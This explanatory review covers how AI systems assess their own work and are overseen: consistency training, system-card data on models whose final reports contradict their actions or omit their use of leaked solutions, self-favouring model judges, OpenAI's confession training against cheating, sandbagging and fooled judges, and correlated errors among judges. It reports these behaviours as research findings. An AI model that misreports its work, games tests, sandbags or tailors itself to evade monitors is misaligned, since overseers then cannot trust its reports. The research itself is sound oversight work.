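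Adding an ordinary objective prevents the trivial solution only if consistency doesn't get too much weight. As an invented example, let a model's total be L − λC, where L is the share of questions it answers correctly, C is the share of comparisons in which it contradicts itself, and λ is the weight on consistency. One model gets 80% right but contradicts itself in 10% of the comparisons, so its total is 0.8 − 0.1λ. Another declines every question, so it is never right and never inconsistent, and its total is 0. The second model wins without L, but adding L makes the first win as long as λ is below 8.

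The reply is strongest when L contains information about what is true. Pres and colleagues also allow L to measure how close the model stays to an earlier version of itself. This measure would stop the model from drifting into constant refusals, but it would also tend to preserve the earlier version's mistakes. They cite Africa and Mani (2026), who found that consistency training amplified sycophancy in models built to study it.

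A consistency objective doesn't determine whether to change a model's behavior or its description of that behavior. When a model endorses honesty but writes deceptive dialogue, developers can remove the inconsistency by training it to write more honest dialogue or to state that it writes deceptive dialogue. Pres and colleagues include both kinds of training in their framework. Changing the description makes the model's account of itself more accurate but leaves the dialogue as deceptive as before.

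They also raise the concern that training for consistency across many situations could encourage a model to form a stable representation of itself, including how developers train and test it. A model with bad aims might use this to anticipate oversight and appear well behaved. They reply that a model that describes its own behaviour reliably should be easier to oversee, and that deception is harder to keep up when an auditor can compare many related answers. Their reply depends on training making the descriptions true as well as consistent, and they acknowledge that consistent behaviour and explanations do not guarantee honesty.

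Answer keys also cover only some of the questions a model will face. If developers have them for arithmetic but not for medical advice, and train for consistency on both, the model could do well on arithmetic while recommending the same wrong dose however the question is phrased, and approving that dose when asked to check it. Before the training, a contradiction between its answers might have revealed the mistake.

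## Self-assessment in deployed systems and in oversight

In everyday use, people seldom have an answer key for checking a model's judgment of its own work. Developers may rely on a coding agent's report that its change works, and laboratories use models to grade tests of other models from the same family. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from the laboratories themselves.

*The Quiet Bundling* tested the coding agents Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.3) as code reviewers. Neither rated its own company's code more favourably. But this doesn't show how an agent treats a change it has just made, and Khullar and colleagues usually found self-attribution bias strongest for such work.

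Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the account of testing published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports how often models' final reports contradicted what they had done during training. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. In training environments that the compared models shared, an automated classifier flagged such contradictions in 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

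A report can also mislead by leaving something out. In another test, the files for a coding task already contained the solution, for example in an earlier version of the code. 70.1% of the time, Mythos 5.1 used such a solution without telling the user, though the sample was small. A report that the bug is fixed would contradict nothing, so a search for contradictions could miss the omission.

### Claude models that grade Claude models

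Laboratories also use models to grade alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deceiving users or helping with fraud. Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions for each model it compared, in which an investigator model probed the tested model in simulated situations. A judge model then scored the tested model's behaviour on several dozen dimensions. For Mythos 5.1, the judge was an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, which was also one of the investigators.

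In the comparison, Mythos 5 scored worse overall than Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. If Mythos 5 judged all three, it did not rate its own transcripts best. This is only weak evidence against a bias toward them, because its behaviour may have deserved an even worse score.

Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review a near-final draft of the alignment assessment, with access to many internal discussions. The review called the draft accurate but noted omissions, including blind spots in the tests that the draft had not listed. Anthropic published the review and agreed with its broad conclusions. Because it listed omissions, the review was not purely lenient, but the assessment rested partly on Mythos 5's own verdicts.

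Models can also affect an evaluation in less visible ways. Peter Wildeford, quoted in the commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that Anthropic had used that model to debug the software for the model's own evaluation. A fault in such software could distort the scores no matter which model served as judge.

Few laboratories appear to have published checks for self-preference in this kind of grading. In Anthropic's check, a model grades transcripts that show unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading output. One version of the prompt attributes each transcript to Claude, and the other attributes it to another company's model. Mythos 5.1 graded the transcripts more leniently, by 0.1 points out of 10, when the prompt named Claude. It was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias.

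Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a similar check. *Section 4b*, part of an outside summary of that card, reports that the bias was below 0.2 points for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has no section on the subject.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also compared two judges, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, from the same outside summary, reports consistent trends and no evidence of self-favouring. But comparing two Claude models can't reveal leniency they share.

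Similarly, a small bias in the label check doesn't mean that the verdicts are accurate, because a judge that overlooked the same deception under both labels would show no bias. Anthropic treats the audit scores as useful mainly for comparing models. Equal leniency towards every Claude model would cancel out in such a comparison, but a fault that the judge never notices would be missing from every score.

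### Confessions

OpenAI has tried to make a model's account of its work more reliable by rewarding the account separately from the work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes experiments with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a report called a confession. The report lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

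During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for completeness, accuracy and coverage of uncertainties. This score affects only the reward for the confession, so the model keeps whatever reward it earned for a bad answer and can earn more by admitting that the answer was bad. Confession training therefore rewards the model for contradicting a bad answer, which training for agreement between answers and verdicts would discourage.

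In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. In its chain of thought, the model acknowledged that the counts might not be exact, but it still put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence of the letter, as though it had counted. In its confession, the model contradicted these labels, reporting that it had not met the requirement and that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

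OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as breaking instructions, inventing facts or cheating on tests. On average, the model failed to comply and then did not confess 4.4% of the time. OpenAI defines this as a share of all responses, not just of the non-compliant ones. If the model had failed to comply in 20% of responses, it would have left 22% of those failures unconfessed (4.4 / 20). If it had failed to comply in 50% of responses, the figure would be about 9%.

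OpenAI found that most missed violations came from real confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not detect its own mistake. Honesty can't prevent these misses, because an honest model will still report that a wrong sum is right if it has not detected the error.

OpenAI also tested what happens when the judge is easy to fool. It trained both the answers and the confessions on word-count tasks, using verdicts from a weaker model that was poor at counting. The answers increasingly fooled this judge with tricks such as the false labels in the letter, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

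Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this with expected rewards in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. Suppose a hard programming task gives the model a 10% chance of passing the tests with a real solution and a 50% chance by cheating. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. If a false confession would fool its judge 50% of the time, an honest one has a higher expected reward when the judge accepts it more often than that, which should be easy when the model can point to exactly how it cheated.

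This argument is strongest for deliberate, visible cheating and weaker for subtle flaws, which may be hard to describe and to verify. The training also uses no labels showing whether the model complied, so the reward depends on how well the judge can assess the evidence in the confession.

Barak and colleagues also tested a newer version of the training. A separate model sorted confessions by whether they named the bad behaviour as a failure, mentioned it elsewhere, expressed doubt about it, left it out or denied it. The trained model more often named the behaviour as a failure when it had misbehaved, but training made little difference when it had not.

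Results appeared to get worse on one test, which looked for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). The test included a motive for sandbagging, a statement that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. Most of the apparent failures were confessions that included an admission that the model had submitted wrong answers, but no explicit statement that it had done so to avoid this threshold.

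Confessions also gave mixed results for monitoring. In many cases, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the chain of thought, although confessions helped in some cases. Barak and colleagues note that some of these tests measured whether a hint had influenced the model, which confessions aren't designed to report. Confessions may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

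These results come from small-scale training and from tests built to provoke failures, so they don't show how often the model would fail to confess in ordinary use.

### Whether a model's description of itself is specific to it

A confession concerns an answer the model has already given, but developers may also want to ask a model how it would behave in situations they haven't tested. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) examined whether such predictions contain anything specific to the model that makes them.

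The researchers used nine evaluations of behaviours such as sycophancy, cheating and lying under pressure. Each evaluation measures how often a model shows the behaviour under several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a right answer when a user objects. The model predicted its rate for each condition, and they calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates.

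They then asked the model the same question about "capable AI agents in general", or had another model make the prediction. The table gives average correlations.

| Information supplied | Model predicts its own behaviour | Model predicts AI agents in general | Another model predicts the first model's behaviour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | – |
| Record of the model's behaviour in other conditions | 0.19 | – | 0.28 |
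| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | – |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. The general question did about as well, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is not statistically significant. An average of other models' predictions about *themselves* reached 0.35, although part of this advantage may come from averaging, which reduces noise. Without averaging, a model's predictions correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

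One explanation would be that all models behave alike, leaving nothing specific to know. To examine this, Blandfort and Pawar estimate

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of other models, and c is the highest correlation possible given the measurement noise. If r were 0.6 and c were 0.9, the share would be 0.56. The share ranged from about 0.04 for performance on exam subjects to about 0.97 for whether agents follow policies. On some evaluations, then, much of a model's behaviour was specific to that model, and self-knowledge could have helped predict it. But in the agent evaluations, the model saw only the start of each task, so a poor prediction may also reflect how hard it is to foresee a long interaction.

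The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that they predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than they did for AI agents in general. With the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. Frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at describing themselves, though the data can't rule out a small improvement.

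Training models on records of their own behaviour improved some of their predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model behaved before training. The gains did not transfer broadly to other kinds of behaviour.

These findings are compatible with OpenAI's. A model can report a wrong word count by checking the letter in front of it, without knowing its own general tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar found that an outside model made better use of a behavioural record than the model that had produced it, so an outside model might also write an equally good confession. Barak and colleagues suggest that the original model may have an advantage because it can draw on the activations from when it wrote the answer. They have not yet tested this by comparing confessions about a model's own answers with confessions about another model's.

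### A fresh context and a hidden author

Moving work to a fresh context removes the conversation that makes it look like the model's own. The evidence that this helps is stronger for rating work than for finding faults. In Khullar and colleagues' experiment, ratings in a fresh context separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly. Song's trial did not show that a separate session found more errors than a single ordinary review.

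A fresh context can also remove evidence. An evaluator that sees only a finished patch can't tell whether the model copied the solution from an old version of the code, and one that sees only the letter will miss the chain of thought where the model admitted the counts might be wrong. To check whether a model's report is honest, the evaluator needs the record of what the model did as well as the result. A user can supply that record in a new conversation, but the published work on confessions does not compare doing so with asking in the original conversation.

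Hiding the author's name from the judge is easy, but it removes only the effect of the name. That effect was small in Anthropic's check and larger in Chae and colleagues' story experiment. Some studies of self-preference found a bias even with names hidden. Hiding names also doesn't prevent mistakes the judge would make no matter who wrote the work.

### Another model as judge

Using a different model to judge the answers removes the most direct form of self-assessment. It helps most if the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do so, using two large collections of multiple-choice answers. When two models both got a question wrong, the study checked whether they had chosen the same wrong option.

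In the HELM collection of 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. In a second collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choices. Some matches could have arisen because one wrong option was especially plausible or because the answer key was wrong, but a judge that shared the mistake would still accept the answer.

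More accurate models shared more of their errors. In HELM, after adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company chose the same wrong option only 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. In the other collection, a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared base architecture another 7.6.

When a judge and the model it grades make the same errors, the model's score can be inflated. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and grades a model that answers 60 correctly by checking whether its answers match the judge's own. Both are right on 55 questions and both are wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on nine of those 15, the judge wrongly approves nine answers and the model scores 64%. If they give the same wrong answer on only five, the model scores 60%, its true accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges generally overestimated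 models less accurate than themselves in this way, and underestimated more accurate ones because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied real verdicts on written answers. They needed a measure of similarity that didn't simply reflect accuracy, since two models that are usually right will usually agree. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), is

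CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For each question, the method multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the observed agreement equals the expected agreement, and 1 is the maximum.

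In an invented example, two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and always give one option a probability of 1. By chance, they would both be right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 / 3), so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of the questions, CAPA is (0.9 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.71.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models' answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). After controlling for the graded model's accuracy, they still found a correlation between similarity and score for every judge, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. A judge will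 also accept more wrong answers from a model that shares its mistakes, so this correlation could arise without favouritism. They also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

A panel of judges has the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. They estimate that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula for correlated measurements gives the same result:

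effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Under this formula, even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones (1 / 0.21). When Hossain and colleagues allowed for shared errors, differences that had looked significant no longer were in up to 28% of their comparisons between systems. The correlation was even stronger among the accurate frontier judges they tested, including between judges from different companies.

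Shared errors extend beyond closely related models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made estimates, and their average errors on each question correlated at about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values. Errors were not distinguishably more alike within model families than across them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of judge, called a decision model. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters or conventions nobody had told the judges about.

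Another model can still be a better choice of evaluator than the model that wrote the answer. Lu and colleagues found that filtering answers helped most when the evaluator came from a different model family. But a second model's approval is weaker evidence than it would be if the two models made their mistakes independently, and knowing which company made each model doesn't reliably show how much weaker.

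### Calibration on the model's own outputs

Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of model and judge against known answers. Hossain and colleagues similarly propose a small set of trusted examples, which can reveal both how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. Developers can use such a sample to correct a judge's overall results:

true share right = (share accepted − f) / (a − f)

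Suppose a model judges its own answers and accepts 84% of them. People check a sample and find that it accepts 90% of the right answers (*a* in the filtering formula) and 60% of the wrong ones (*f*). The corrected share of right answers is (0.84 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60), or 80%.

The sample has to come from the same model's work. If the developers had used another model's answers, and the judge had accepted only 20% of the wrong ones, the formula would have given 91%. Khullar and colleagues' evaluators were likewise more accurate on patches from other sources than on their own. The sample should also use the same prompt and conversation format as the real system, since both can change the verdict.

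The correction adjusts only the overall share and doesn't show which accepted answers are wrong. It can also be imprecise. If the 60% came from 50 wrong answers, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 74%, and the corrected share of right answers could range from 63% to 86%, even if a were known exactly.

Studying rare failures requires far larger samples. At the rate at which Anthropic's classifier flagged them for Mythos 5.1, 1,000 randomly chosen episodes would contain about two clear cases of a false final report. Developers can find more by checking the cases that a judge flags as suspicious, but they also need to check a random sample of the cases it accepts, because those include the errors it missed.
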